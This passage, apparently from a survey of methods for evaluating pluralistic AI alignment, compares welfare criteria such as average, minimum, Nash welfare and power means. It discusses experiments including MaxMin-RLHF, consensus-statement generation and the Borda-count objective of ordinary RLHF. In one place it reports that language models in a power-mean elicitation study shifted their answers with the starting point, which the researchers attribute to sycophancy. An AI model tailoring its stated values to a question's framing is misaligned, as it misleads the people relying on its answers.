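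If the formula mattered, each statement should have scored best under the formula that selected it, but none did. Only one of the nine comparisons (three pairs of statements under three formulas) had a confidence interval that excluded chance. In that comparison, the statement chosen for its average rating had a higher minimum rating than the one chosen for its minimum, the opposite of what the formulas should produce. This result deserves little weight because, if there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, at least one of nine 95% intervals would exclude chance about 37% of the time.

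The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Bakker and colleagues don't give its sample size, but subtracting the participants in their other evaluations from the total of 1,687 leaves 291, or between 58 and 73 groups. A similar experiment with 224 participants measured a win rate of 59.4%, with an interval from 53.7% to 64.7%. At that precision, a true win rate of 53% or 54% would usually be indistinguishable from chance.

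The choice of criterion did not have much room to make a large difference either. Bakker and colleagues describe the advantage of picking the best of 16 drafts, instead of taking a single draft, as similar in size to that 59.4% win rate. If choosing among drafts helps this little, changing the formula that chooses among the same drafts will probably help less.

Many groups also had little to disagree about. In Bakker and colleagues' main evaluations, every member was on the same side for about half of the questions. Even on the divisive questions, 40.8% of the time the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The researchers suggest that choosing by the average rating already raised the lowest rating, which left little for the other formulas to improve.

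Another possible explanation is that the reward model's predicted scores had no common zero across members, because it learned only which of two statements the same person would prefer. Unlike the average, the minimum requires a common zero, so the system may have protected the member whose scores happened to start lowest instead of the one who disagreed most.

Bakker and colleagues rightly conclude only that their results don't show different formulas leading to different behaviour. The experiment doesn't establish that the formula is unimportant, even for this system.

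### A benchmark where the criteria agree by design

The 90% agreement in *GT-HarmBench* comes largely from the kinds of games it includes, so it is weaker evidence than one might expect from a benchmark with 1,535 scenarios. Each scenario has two players with two options each and nearly symmetrical payoffs. In four of the six games, some outcome where the players coordinate is better for both than any outcome where they don't, so the sum, the minimum and the product of the two payoffs must all favour coordination.

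The other two games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, allow one player to gain at the other's expense. If both cooperate, each gets R. If only one does, the other gets a higher payoff T and the cooperator gets a lower payoff S. The minimum always favours mutual cooperation, because R is greater than S. The sum does so only if

2R > T + S

All 490 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios meet this condition by a wide margin. The 379 Chicken scenarios are close to the boundary, and every disagreement in the benchmark comes from them.

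| Highest total in Chicken | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 61% |
| Tie between the two outcomes | 33% |
| One player gives way | 6% |

Most of the disagreements are therefore ties under the sum that the other two criteria break. The sum ranks a different outcome higher in only about 23 scenarios, or 1.5% of the benchmark.

The language model GPT-5.1 generated the payoffs. When the researchers redrew them at random while keeping each player's order of preference, the outcome with the highest total changed in 67% of draws for Chicken, mostly because the new payoffs broke ties. The ranking of the 15 models barely changed, with no model moving more than two places. This stability supports the researchers' decision to report one measure for this benchmark. It provides little evidence about a population with a large majority and a small minority, which no symmetrical two-player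 game can represent.

### Ranking methods by their worst-case average

Some theoretical work ranks training methods without collecting satisfaction scores. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proved the results that Halpern and colleagues summarise on distortion, the worst-case shortfall in average satisfaction. When people's choices respond sharply to differences in reward, Nash learning from human feedback has at most about half the distortion of ordinary reward learning. With the sharpness parameter η at 20, Nash learning can guarantee about a tenth of the best average satisfaction, while reward learning can guarantee no more than about a twentieth.

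This ranking is clear, but it applies only to the average. For the earlier example with groups of 60%, 30% and 10%, the table shows the best possible average divided by each policy's average.

| Policy | Best average ÷ achieved average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Always serve the largest group | 1.0 | 0 |
| Proportional shares | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| Equal shares | 1.8 | 0.33 |

The policy with a perfect ratio gives 40% of users nothing, and the worst-group criterion ranks the policies in the reverse order. A method with low distortion could behave like any of these policies when the population is this divided.

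A worst-case guarantee also doesn't predict which method will do best for a typical population, even when methods are judged by average utility. For example, Armstrong and Mattei cite a proof that the Borda count's distortion has no upper limit when voters give only rankings. Yet the Borda count produces the highest expected average utility of any voting rule when utilities are independent and uniformly distributed. An evaluator with data from a real population should therefore treat distortion as a measure of risk and still compare the methods' scores on that population.

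### Conflict, variety and optimisation

A small model helps to explain why the criterion matters in some of these experiments and not in others. Suppose a method gives two equal groups satisfaction of q + d and q − d, where q is its general quality and d is how far it favours one group. Ignoring the sign of d,

average = q  
minimum = q − d  
Nash welfare = √(q² − d²)

All three criteria increase with quality (q), but only the minimum and Nash welfare decrease with favouritism (d). Their winner can differ from the average's only if the method with the highest q also has a larger d than some close rival. For example, a method with q = 6.1 and d = 2 beats one with q = 6.0 and d = 0.4 on the average, but loses on the minimum (4.1 against 5.6) and on Nash welfare (5.8 against 6.0). If the first method's q were 8, it would win on all three.

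The depth of conflict within a group limits how large d can get. In Clean Up, someone has to do the unpaid work, so a productive group can easily leave some agents with nothing. By contrast, in about half of the consensus rounds, the whole group started on the same side.

Variety among the candidates matters because a criterion can only select from those available. The 16 drafts in each consensus round came from the same model and the same opinions, and the model had been trained to write statements that people rated highly, so drafts that strongly favoured one side were probably rare. The Clean Up results fit this explanation. Total return and Nash welfare usually agreed on the best setting for a single learner, but never on the best choice from the full range of learners.

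The strength of optimisation also seems to matter. Among the weaker Clean Up settings, those that produced more apples also tended to have higher Nash welfare, because in the least productive ones almost nobody ate. Mohamed and colleagues found that this pattern held only up to about 800 apples with three agents and 1,000 with five. Above that, some settings kept improving on both measures, while others produced more by leaving a few agents with little. Once a method has made the easy gains that can help everyone, further gains are more likely to come at somebody's expense.

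If that holds for language models, a weak system is a poor guide to how much the criterion will matter for a strong one. Picking the best of 16 drafts is mild optimisation compared with training a policy directly on a welfare formula. *Who Should We Listen to More?* used the welfare setting to decide whose preferences to collect, and found that it had only a small effect on the final policy. Weak optimisation may also explain that result.

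None of these studies varied one of the three factors on its own, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. A consensus experiment could test it by comparing divisive questions with the rest, increasing the number of drafts from 16 to several hundred, and adding drafts written to favour one side. If the explanation is right, the three formulas should start to select statements that people rate differently, with the largest differences on the divisive questions.

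## Choosing the criterion before the comparison

An evaluator who sees the scores first can often find a criterion that favours their preferred method. In the earlier example with groups of 60%, 30% and 10%, method A has the highest average, B the highest Nash welfare and C the highest minimum. Choosing the criterion beforehand prevents this, but the evaluator still has to justify the choice. Economists and philosophers have defended all four criteria, though usually for larger questions than how a chatbot should answer.

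### Harsanyi's case for the average

The best-known argument for the average comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published two theorems in the 1950s. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the conditions of the first, the Aggregation Theorem:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory, so every outcome has a score and gambles rank by their expected score.
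2. The overall ranking, which covers what is better for everyone taken together, follows it too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall ranking must then match a weighted sum of people's utilities. The minimum fails this requirement. Suppose a coin toss gives two people satisfaction of either 9 and 1 or 1 and 9, while the alternative gives both of them 4 for certain. Each person expects 5 from the toss, so condition 3 favours it. An evaluator who takes the minimum after the toss gets 1 and chooses the certain option, which both people like less. An evaluator who takes the minimum of expected satisfaction gets 5 and chooses the toss, but this violates expected utility theory because both results of the toss rank below the certain option. Nash welfare has the same problem,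 since it is 3 when calculated after the toss and 5 when calculated before it, whereas the average is 5 in both cases.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by asking what people would choose if they had the same chance of being anyone in society.

Some critics reject condition 2. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that when two people want something only one can have, tossing a coin is better than handing it to one of them, because the toss gives both a chance. A more common criticism, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that the theorem adds up numbers that describe how people rank gambles, and these may not measure well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection". For example, if everyone's utility were the square root of their well-being, the sum of utilities would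 rank options in the same order as a power mean of well-being with p = ½.

Greaves replies that "well-being" probably had no precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) instead start from a utilitarian ranking of risk-free options and assume that it extends to gambles under the theorem's conditions. Anyone else who accepts those conditions must then use a weighted version of the same utilitarian sum.

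Averaging five-point ratings requires a further assumption, because ratings don't come from choices between gambles. Harsanyi's theorem supports averaging them only if people would take the same risk to move from 1 to 2 as to move from 4 to 5.

### Rawls and the worst-served group

John Rawls used a similar thought experiment and reached a different answer. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose the principles of their society without knowing who they will be. Harsanyi assumed that the people choosing had equal odds of being anyone. Rawls thought they would have no basis for assigning odds and would be bound by their choice for life, so they would choose principles that make the worst position as good as possible.

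Rawls applied this principle to the *basic structure* of society, the main political and economic institutions that shape people's whole lives. He also measured people's positions by *primary goods*, such as income and opportunities, rather than by satisfaction. In 1974 he wrote that he didn't intend the principle for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. A chatbot's answer about car-free streets is much closer to the doctor's decision than to a constitution, so Rawls's argument does not support judging it by worst-group satisfaction, even if that criterion is called "Rawlsian".

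A better argument for using it with AI systems starts from individual complaints. The people a method serves worst have the strongest complaint against it, and many small gains for others don't answer that complaint. This resembles the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that principles should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to judgements about harmful outputs. It suggests choosing annotators whom the harm would affect most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it. It also suggests that where disagreement is serious, a developer might even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly.

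The main objection to using the minimum as the criterion is that it allows any loss to the majority in exchange for a tiny gain to the worst-served group. The argument from complaints is a good reply to this objection only when the stakes are high. For example, a group's complaint that the assistant is slightly curt does not justify making everyone else's answers much worse.

### Nash's bargaining conditions

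Nash welfare (p = 0) balances the average and the minimum, but every other p between 1 and minus infinity does too. This balance is therefore not a reason to pick p = 0, though researchers sometimes use it as one, as *Balancing Act* (2024) does when choosing among reward functions.

John Nash's bargaining theory of 1950 does provide a reason. Two people can gain by agreeing, and each has a known fallback if they don't. Nash required four things of the agreement:

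- Neither person could gain more without the other losing.
- People in symmetrical positions gain equally.
- Changing the units or zero point of either person's utility makes no difference.
- Removing options that the two would not have chosen makes no difference.

Only one agreement always meets all four conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two gains. The proof is short:

1. Measure gains from the fallback, and rescale them so that the product is highest where both people gain 1.
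2. No available option can then have total gains above 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that option and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a higher product.
3. If every pair of gains with a total of up to 2 were available, the situation would be symmetrical, and the first two conditions would select (1, 1).
4. Removing the pairs that aren't really available doesn't change this choice, and neither does undoing the rescaling.

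The fallbacks may be unfair, since someone who can easily walk away gets a better deal. Kaneko and Nakamura's derivation avoids this problem by replacing the fallbacks with an outcome that is bad for everyone. It covers any number of people, and its conditions include treating everyone alike.

For an assistant, the worst outcome might be a refusal, an insult or dangerous advice, and the result depends on which one sets the zero point. Lowering the zero point brings the Nash welfare ranking closer to a ranking by average score, because the differences between scores become smaller relative to the scores themselves. In the three-group example, lowering it by 0.3 adds 0.3 to every score, and A wins instead of B.

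### Equal claims to influence

The argument for proportional representation is that if an assistant has the power to shape what millions of people read, each of them has an equal claim to a say in its output. A tenth of the users should therefore determine about a tenth of it. This claim doesn't depend on how badly off they are or how much they would gain, so there is no need to compare satisfaction between people. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a related reason for varying the answers to controversial questions, which is that any single answer leaves out relevant considerations from one side.

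Equal influence ignores how much people have at stake. If one tenth of users depend on an answer for their safety and another tenth are mildly curious, both groups get the same influence. Defenders can reply that somebody would otherwise have to judge whose stakes are higher, and could abuse that power. This is a good reply when people disagree about politics or religion, but a poor one when a wrong answer could injure someone.

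### Matching the criterion to the use

These arguments suggest a different default for each use of an assistant.

| Use | Default criterion |
|---|---|
| One answer that everyone shares | Nash welfare, or the average if stakes are low and different groups lose each time |
| Many separate conversations | Average, with each group's score beside it |
| A slate of options | Proportional representation |
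| Risk of serious harm to a badly served group | Worst group, scored on harm |

A shared answer, such as a group's consensus statement, resembles a bargain because everyone gets the same version. If the same minority loses every time, the average can hide that minority's large total loss, while Nash welfare penalises it.

In separate conversations, the assistant can adapt to each user, so it can serve one group well without serving another badly. The average then mostly reflects how many users the assistant fails and how badly. The criterion still affects how the assistant should handle uncertainty about what a user wants. Suppose its best guess has a value of 1 for 90% of users and 0 for the rest, while asking a clarifying question first gives every user an answer worth 0.85. Guessing has the higher average (0.90), but asking has the higher minimum and Nash welfare. *When to Ask a Question*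 (2026) studies this problem across all degrees of inequality aversion, from the average to the minimum.

To produce a slate of answers, Conitzer and colleagues suggest using a voting rule that picks several winners and listing them as bullet points. Each group can then have some of its preferred answers on the list.

Where serious harm is possible, the evaluator should score harm directly, so that a group that merely dislikes the assistant's tone doesn't count as the worst served. Setting a floor may work better than ranking methods by the worst-served group's score. The evaluator would reject any method that harms some group more often than an agreed limit, then rank the rest by their average score. This prevents a trivial improvement for one group from outweighing large benefits to everyone else, although someone has to justify the limit.

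### Asking stakeholders how much inequality matters

An evaluator could also let the people affected choose p. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 UK adults how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. On a scale where a rise from 2 to 3 was set at 100, the median answer for a rise from 9 to 10 was 49. The answers as a whole imply an inequality aversion of 0.48, or p ≈ 0.52. The health surveys described earlier had medians of p ≈ −8 and p ≈ −10. In the three-group example, A wins at p = 0.52 and B wins at −8 and −10.

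People may care more about inequality in health than in life satisfaction, but the form of the question also affects their answers. Layard and Oparina compare the results of their direct survey with a study by Cooper and colleagues that asked 300 UK adults to choose between gambles over life satisfaction. If raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 is worth 100, raising someone's from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in the direct survey, but only about 2 to 13 in the gamble study.

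Estimates of inequality aversion also vary with how well respondents understood the questions. About a fifth of the direct survey's respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and their answers imply an inequality aversion of −0.10. The two groups who found the questions clearest had values of 0.68 and 0.61, or p ≈ 0.32 and p ≈ 0.39. B wins at p ≈ 0.32, and A and B nearly tie at p ≈ 0.39.

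Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, propose a procedure that needs only a few questions. It uses losses instead of satisfaction, so p runs from 1 (the average loss) to infinity (the largest loss). It also assumes that the group weights are already known. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a range that contains the person's p.
2. Construct two outcomes that would be equally bad for someone in the middle of the range.
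3. Ask which outcome the person prefers, and discard the half of the range that doesn't fit the answer.
4. Repeat until the power means at the two ends of the range are almost the same.

Suppose, for example, that there are two equally large groups. In one outcome, the first group loses 1 and the second loses nothing. In the other, both groups lose 0.75. These outcomes are equally bad at p ≈ 2.4. Someone who prefers the shared loss must have a higher p, so the next question raises that loss to 0.875. Each answer halves the range that could contain the shared loss at which the person is indifferent, and five questions are enough to estimate that loss to within 0.01.

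Becquey and colleagues tested the procedure on four language models, with a tolerance of 0.0001. It took no more than 10 questions on average and never more than 25. But the results depended on where the search began. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four models ended up close to the average when the search started at p = 1 and tended to be more egalitarian when it started at infinity. The researchers suggest that this was due to sycophancy.

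The paper reports no test on people, and the first question might also influence their later answers. A survey should therefore start respondents at different points and check whether their answers converge. It should also repeat some early questions, because one careless answer can rule out a respondent's true p for the rest of a simple search.

The resulting p applies only to losses. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) shows that power means of losses and of satisfaction are not equivalent, except for the average and the worst case. For example, Nash welfare is zero if one group has zero satisfaction, but no power mean of losses with finite p penalizes a total loss to one group that severely. The evaluator must therefore either score the methods by their losses or rewrite the questions in terms of satisfaction.

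*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) proposes estimating p from an institution's past decisions instead of from surveys. The estimate shows which trade-offs the institution made, but not whether the people affected would accept them.

### What judgements about single cases miss

Asking people to judge individual cases can completely hide their concern for equality. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove this with a simple example in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. A rule must give each of two identical goods to one of two people, here called Ann and Ben, and an egalitarian wants each person to get one. Someone asks the egalitarian who should get the first good but doesn't mention the second. The right answer is Ann if Ben gets the second good and Ben if Ann does. If the egalitarian gives both possibilities equal weight, the reasons for choosing Ann and Ben cancel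 out.

Any other priority, however weak, then determines the answers. Suppose the person puts 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on helping a relative, Ann. They will tend to choose Ann for both goods, and a system trained on these choices will learn a rule based only on family. That rule scores 0.85 below the best one, while the worst possible rule, giving both goods to Ben, scores 0.95 below it.

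More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because the answers fit a person with no egalitarian priority equally well. The earlier problem of having one comparison per annotator concerned differences between people, and a second comparison could solve it. Here the missing information is about a single person's view of how a system should treat everyone.

So votes on individual chatbot answers are poor evidence of which criterion people would choose. Survey questions should instead show how well each group fares over all its use of the system. The health surveys did something similar by showing total years of life for rich and poor. The power-mean procedure can do it too, if the numbers describe long-run results and respondents know this.

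Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their principles in their own words and then using comparisons to estimate how much weight each principle has. They also recommend letting people say they are torn or indifferent. They found signs of indecision in 18 of 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation. In simulations, allowing such answers often made people's priorities much quicker to learn, but the full method still needs testing on people.

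### Preparing for several criteria

If stakeholders disagree about p, developers can prepare a few policies that together score well across the range. In an overview from Carnegie Mellon University, Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, recommend this so that decision-makers needn't commit to one definition of welfare in advance. Kim and colleagues provide an algorithm:

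1. Choose the fraction α of the best possible score that the set must reach at every p, such as 90%.
2. Find the best policy for p = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of groups. With 12 groups and α = 90%, this is p ≈ −24. The policy is then also good enough at every lower p, including the minimum.
3. Search for a higher p up to which this policy still reaches the target, and find the best policy for that new p.
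4. Repeat until the set covers every p up to 1.

In three tests, Kim and colleagues never needed more than 10 policies to get close to the best score at every p. For the health-call programme, two policies achieved 98% of the best score. However, the search can require a lot of computation. In the disaster-relief simulation, the algorithm solved 19 optimisation problems to find three policies that achieved 94%, while a version that solved only two achieved 92%. Larger sets weren't always better. In a taxi simulation, eight policies achieved 87% and three achieved 97%, probably because of randomness in training. None of the tests involved language models.

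The same idea works for existing methods. In the three-group example, B is enough for a 90% target, but a 95% target requires all three methods. Decision-makers can then choose based on what each group would get, which is easier to discuss than a value of p. They should agree beforehand on who makes the final choice, since otherwise a developer could pick a favourite from the set.

An evaluator can also report the range of p over which each method wins. In the example, B wins for p between about −19 and 0.39, which includes the medians from both health surveys. At the life-satisfaction median, p ≈ 0.52, A leads by less than 2%, so B is a reasonable overall recommendation.

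The evaluator should fix the range of p and the group weights before seeing the scores, to prevent selective reporting. Proportional representation isn't a power mean, so its result should be reported separately.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating people's combined preferences as the goal of alignment. They argue that the preferences that researchers collect often don't measure welfare. For example, people might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but also think it should respect copyright. Annotators who rate harmfulness are judging whether an answer meets a standard, so a majority that doesn't notice some form of discrimination can outvote the people harmed by it. Even accurate preferences may not be comparable between people, or between one person's competing values.

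One proposal is that the people affected should negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays. A general assistant and a self-driving car would follow different standards, and everyone should have reason to accept each one. Where people can't agree, they could often use separate systems, or developers could apply the standards that people would hypothetically agree to.

Some of their criticisms apply mainly to a single powerful AI system that runs society by maximising everyone's preferences. They argue that the necessary computation would be impossible and that no developer would have an incentive to build such a system. An evaluator who compares a few chatbots has neither problem.

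An evaluator should ask raters a specific question, such as whether an answer helped them or whether it was acceptable to show others, and should not combine scores from the two questions. If the people affected have agreed on standards, the evaluator can first exclude methods that violate them and then compare how satisfied people are with the rest.

Negotiation still requires a choice of criterion, because developers need a theory of fair agreement to predict what people would hypothetically agree to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two kinds. One requires everyone to gain from a fair starting point under conditions of symmetry, which is close to Nash's theory. The other, following Rawls and Scanlon, requires reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. Developers setting the standards would therefore face much the same choice as evaluators scoring the answers.

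## Why a method does well when scored by its own training objective

Developers often use the same aggregation rule to train a method and to evaluate it, which is called *matched evaluation*. For example, they train a method to raise the lowest group score and then compare it with other methods by that score. Under ideal conditions, no other method can score higher, so a win isn't evidence that the rule is good. Real training falls short of those conditions, so in practice a matched result mainly shows how well the training worked.

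### A win guaranteed in advance

Write Π for the set of policies that training could produce, u(π) for the satisfaction profile of policy π, and W for an aggregation rule. A method that maximises W perfectly finds a policy π* with

W(u(π*)) ≥ W(u(π)) for every policy π in Π

If the rivals' policies also belong to Π, none of them can score higher on W. This is true for any rule, however bad. For example, if a method maximised the satisfaction of left-handed users, no rival in Π could score higher on that measure.

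Suppose that A, B and C from the earlier three-group example are the only policies available. A team that trains for the average finds A, one that trains for Nash welfare finds B, and one that trains for the minimum finds C. If each team scores all three policies by its own training objective, each can truthfully report that its method beat the other two.

The inequality determines which method scores highest but not by how much, so the margin can still be informative. C's minimum is 0.05 higher than B's and 0.50 higher than A's. A team that cares about the minimum would learn that training for Nash welfare lowers it only slightly, while training for the average reduces it by more than half.

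### What breaks the guarantee

Training works with estimated satisfaction scores and usually stops short of the exact maximum. Suppose that every group's estimated score is within ε of its true score, whatever the policy, and that training ends within δ of the best estimated value of W. If W is the average or the minimum, a rival can beat the method by at most

2ε + δ

The method's policy may be up to ε worse than estimated, the rival's may be up to ε better, and the optimiser fell short of the optimum by δ. The method could therefore lose by up to 2ε + δ, which is 0.12 when ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.02. Nash welfare has no similarly simple bound, because a small error in a score near zero can change it a lot.

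Errors in the learned rewards can be large for small groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that fits a reward model to each group and trains the policy to raise the lowest group's reward. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of its experiments, in which the majority wants positive film reviews and the minority wants short ones. MaxMin-RLHF served smaller minorities worse, and the minority came close to parity with the majority only when its share reached about 20%. A policy trained on the true rewards did much better for small minorities, so the problem was the learned rewards and not the rule of raising the lowest group's reward.

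MaxMin-RLHF is least reliable for small groups, often the ones it should protect, because it learns each group's reward from that group's comparisons alone. The error bound that Mukherjee and colleagues use is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group with a tenth as much data has a bound about three times as wide. Their own method, SharedRep-RLHF, learns features common to all groups from the whole dataset and estimates only the weights on those features separately for each group. It raised win rates by up to 20%. Both methods aim to maximise the lowest group reward, so this comparison tests how well they are trained to do that, not whether it is the right rule.

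The guarantee can also fail on new data. Halpern and colleagues list three ways in which a reward model must generalise: to new responses, to new prompts and to people who gave no feedback. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) documents a failure to generalise with a worst-group objective. Large networks fitted their training data perfectly, so every group's training loss was near zero and the objective had little left to improve. Some groups still did badly on new data. Stronger regularisation or earlier stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

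The penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting model has a similar effect. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the lowest reward minus this penalty, but evaluators usually score the lowest reward alone. A method with a weaker penalty could therefore score higher than MaxMin-RLHF even if both optimisers worked perfectly.

Zhong and colleagues choose the policy with the highest Nash welfare under the least favourable rewards that still fit the data, which keeps it from exploiting rewards that few comparisons support. They prove that the policy's true Nash welfare falls short of the best possible by at most an amount that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons per party. The proof requires, among other things, that the comparisons cover the kinds of responses the best policy would give. The result shows that the method can come close to maximising Nash welfare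 with enough data, but not that Nash welfare is the right objective.

### Five places where training and evaluation can match

An evaluator who changes only the aggregation rule may leave other matches in place.

| What training and evaluation share | Example | What a win may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | Training for the lowest group score and reporting it | The choice of rule |
| Per-person score | Reporting the same loss that training minimised | A good fit to that loss |
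| Judge model | One language model supplies the training preferences and marks the answers | The judge's quirks, such as a taste for long answers |
| Selection of hyperparameters | Picking the settings that score highest on the reported criterion | Extra tuning towards the criterion |
| Format terms | Awarding points for a layout that only one method has learned | The layout |

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a clear example of the first two. Its method uses no reward model. It measures how badly the policy fits each group's comparisons and minimises the largest of these losses by giving more weight to groups whose losses have been high. In the main experiment, the groups were survey respondents from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The researchers treated each country's most popular answer to a question as the preferred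 response and a random other answer as the rejected one. They compared the robust method with its ordinary version on the worst country's loss and accuracy, and the robust method did better on both.

The loss uses the same per-person score and the same rule for combining scores as the training objective. Accuracy, the share of pairs that the model orders correctly, is a different per-person score but is closely related to the loss. Neither measures whether people in the worst-scoring country would like the model's answers.

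The same paper's synthetic experiments include a more independent measure. Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they could calculate how much reward the worst-served group lost under the learned policy. The robust method still did better on this measure, which isn't part of the training loss. This is better evidence that the method helps the worst-served group, although the measure and the training objective both use the worst group's result.

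Hyperparameter tuning can make a method's training objective match the scoring criterion again, even after an evaluator has removed the other sources of that match. Ramesh and colleagues describe a version of their method with a parameter that trades worst-group performance against the average. Someone who tunes it by worst-group score will tend to choose a setting close to the pure worst-group objective. In the Clean Up game, this kind of selection alone quadrupled Nash welfare.

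Overlap between the training objective and the evaluation score is easiest to miss when it involves format terms, because they are part of a number called welfare. In *GTAlign*, for instance, 40% of the language model's own welfare depends on the format of its reasoning and the quality of a payoff matrix that the method trains it to write.

### Ordinary reward learning maximises the Borda score

Papers often present ordinary RLHF as a neutral average that a pluralistic method improves on. But it has an objective of its own, the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF, building on much older results about the Bradley–Terry model. In the idealised case described earlier, training chooses rewards r to minimise

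−(average over pairs y, z of P(y preferred to z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Halpern and colleagues give a short derivation:

1. At the minimum, a tiny change in r(y) leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every answer y,

   average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

2. The right-hand side is y's Borda score, its chance of winning against a randomly drawn answer.
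3. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer. One answer therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The Borda winner can differ from the answer with the highest average satisfaction. In the example below, people always choose the answer they value more.

| Answer | 60% of people | 40% of people | Average | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
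| F | 1 | 0 | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.70** |
| H | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

F has the highest average and beats each of the other answers by 60% to 40%. Ordinary reward learning, the baseline, still ranks G first because everyone prefers G to H. Its fitted rewards predict that 58% of people prefer G to F, when only 40% do. Nash welfare and the minimum, which protect the minority, also favour G here.

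Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises students on college admissions, where most users come from high-income families. Information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, slightly annoys the majority and greatly benefits the rest. Including it raises average satisfaction, but most votes go against it, so the assistant learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that the Borda ranking and the ranking by average satisfaction agree if, roughly, people disagree to the same extent about every answer. Questions where one answer is divisive and another is bland don't meet this condition.

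They also show that an answer's Borda score equals its average percentile in people's own rankings. Ordinary reward learning therefore maximises average satisfaction, with satisfaction measured by percentile. An evaluator who reports average win rates is using something close to the baseline's own objective.

A small change in data preparation can alter that objective. Developers often replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. F would then rank first in the example. Two baselines both called "standard RLHF" can therefore favour different answers.

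The table sets these baselines beside the pluralistic methods.

| Method | What training aims for |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learning | Highest Borda score |
| Ordinary reward learning on majority labels | Most majority wins (Copeland) |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Highest minimum of the learned group rewards |
| SharedRep-RLHF | The same minimum, with features learned from all groups |
| Group robust preference optimisation | Smallest worst-group loss on comparisons |
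| Multi-party RLHF (Zhong and colleagues) | Highest average, Nash welfare or minimum under cautious estimates of each party's reward |

### The MaxMin-RLHF experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues' 2024 experiments used models that are now very dated, but they illustrate several ways an evaluation can match a method's training objective. In the smaller experiment, which used GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A policy trained on a single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

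In the larger experiment, with Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated users from two groups with different preferences. The researchers first trained single reward models on various mixtures of the groups and tested how often each model predicted the users' choices. They reported accuracy for each group and a total that weights the groups equally. The last column below instead weights each group by its share of the training mixture.

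| Majority : minority | Majority | Minority | Groups equal | Weighted as in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

At 10 : 1, the model harms the minority by predicting the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. But the equal-group total falls because it weights the groups differently than training did. With the training weights, accuracy is the same at 10 : 1 as at 1 : 1, so the reward model still did what it was trained to do, which was to fit most of the votes.

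The researchers then trained policies and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policies' answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives this win rate for each group in three datasets, with the majority group first.

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1 : 1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
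| Single reward, 2 : 1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6 : 1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10 : 1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

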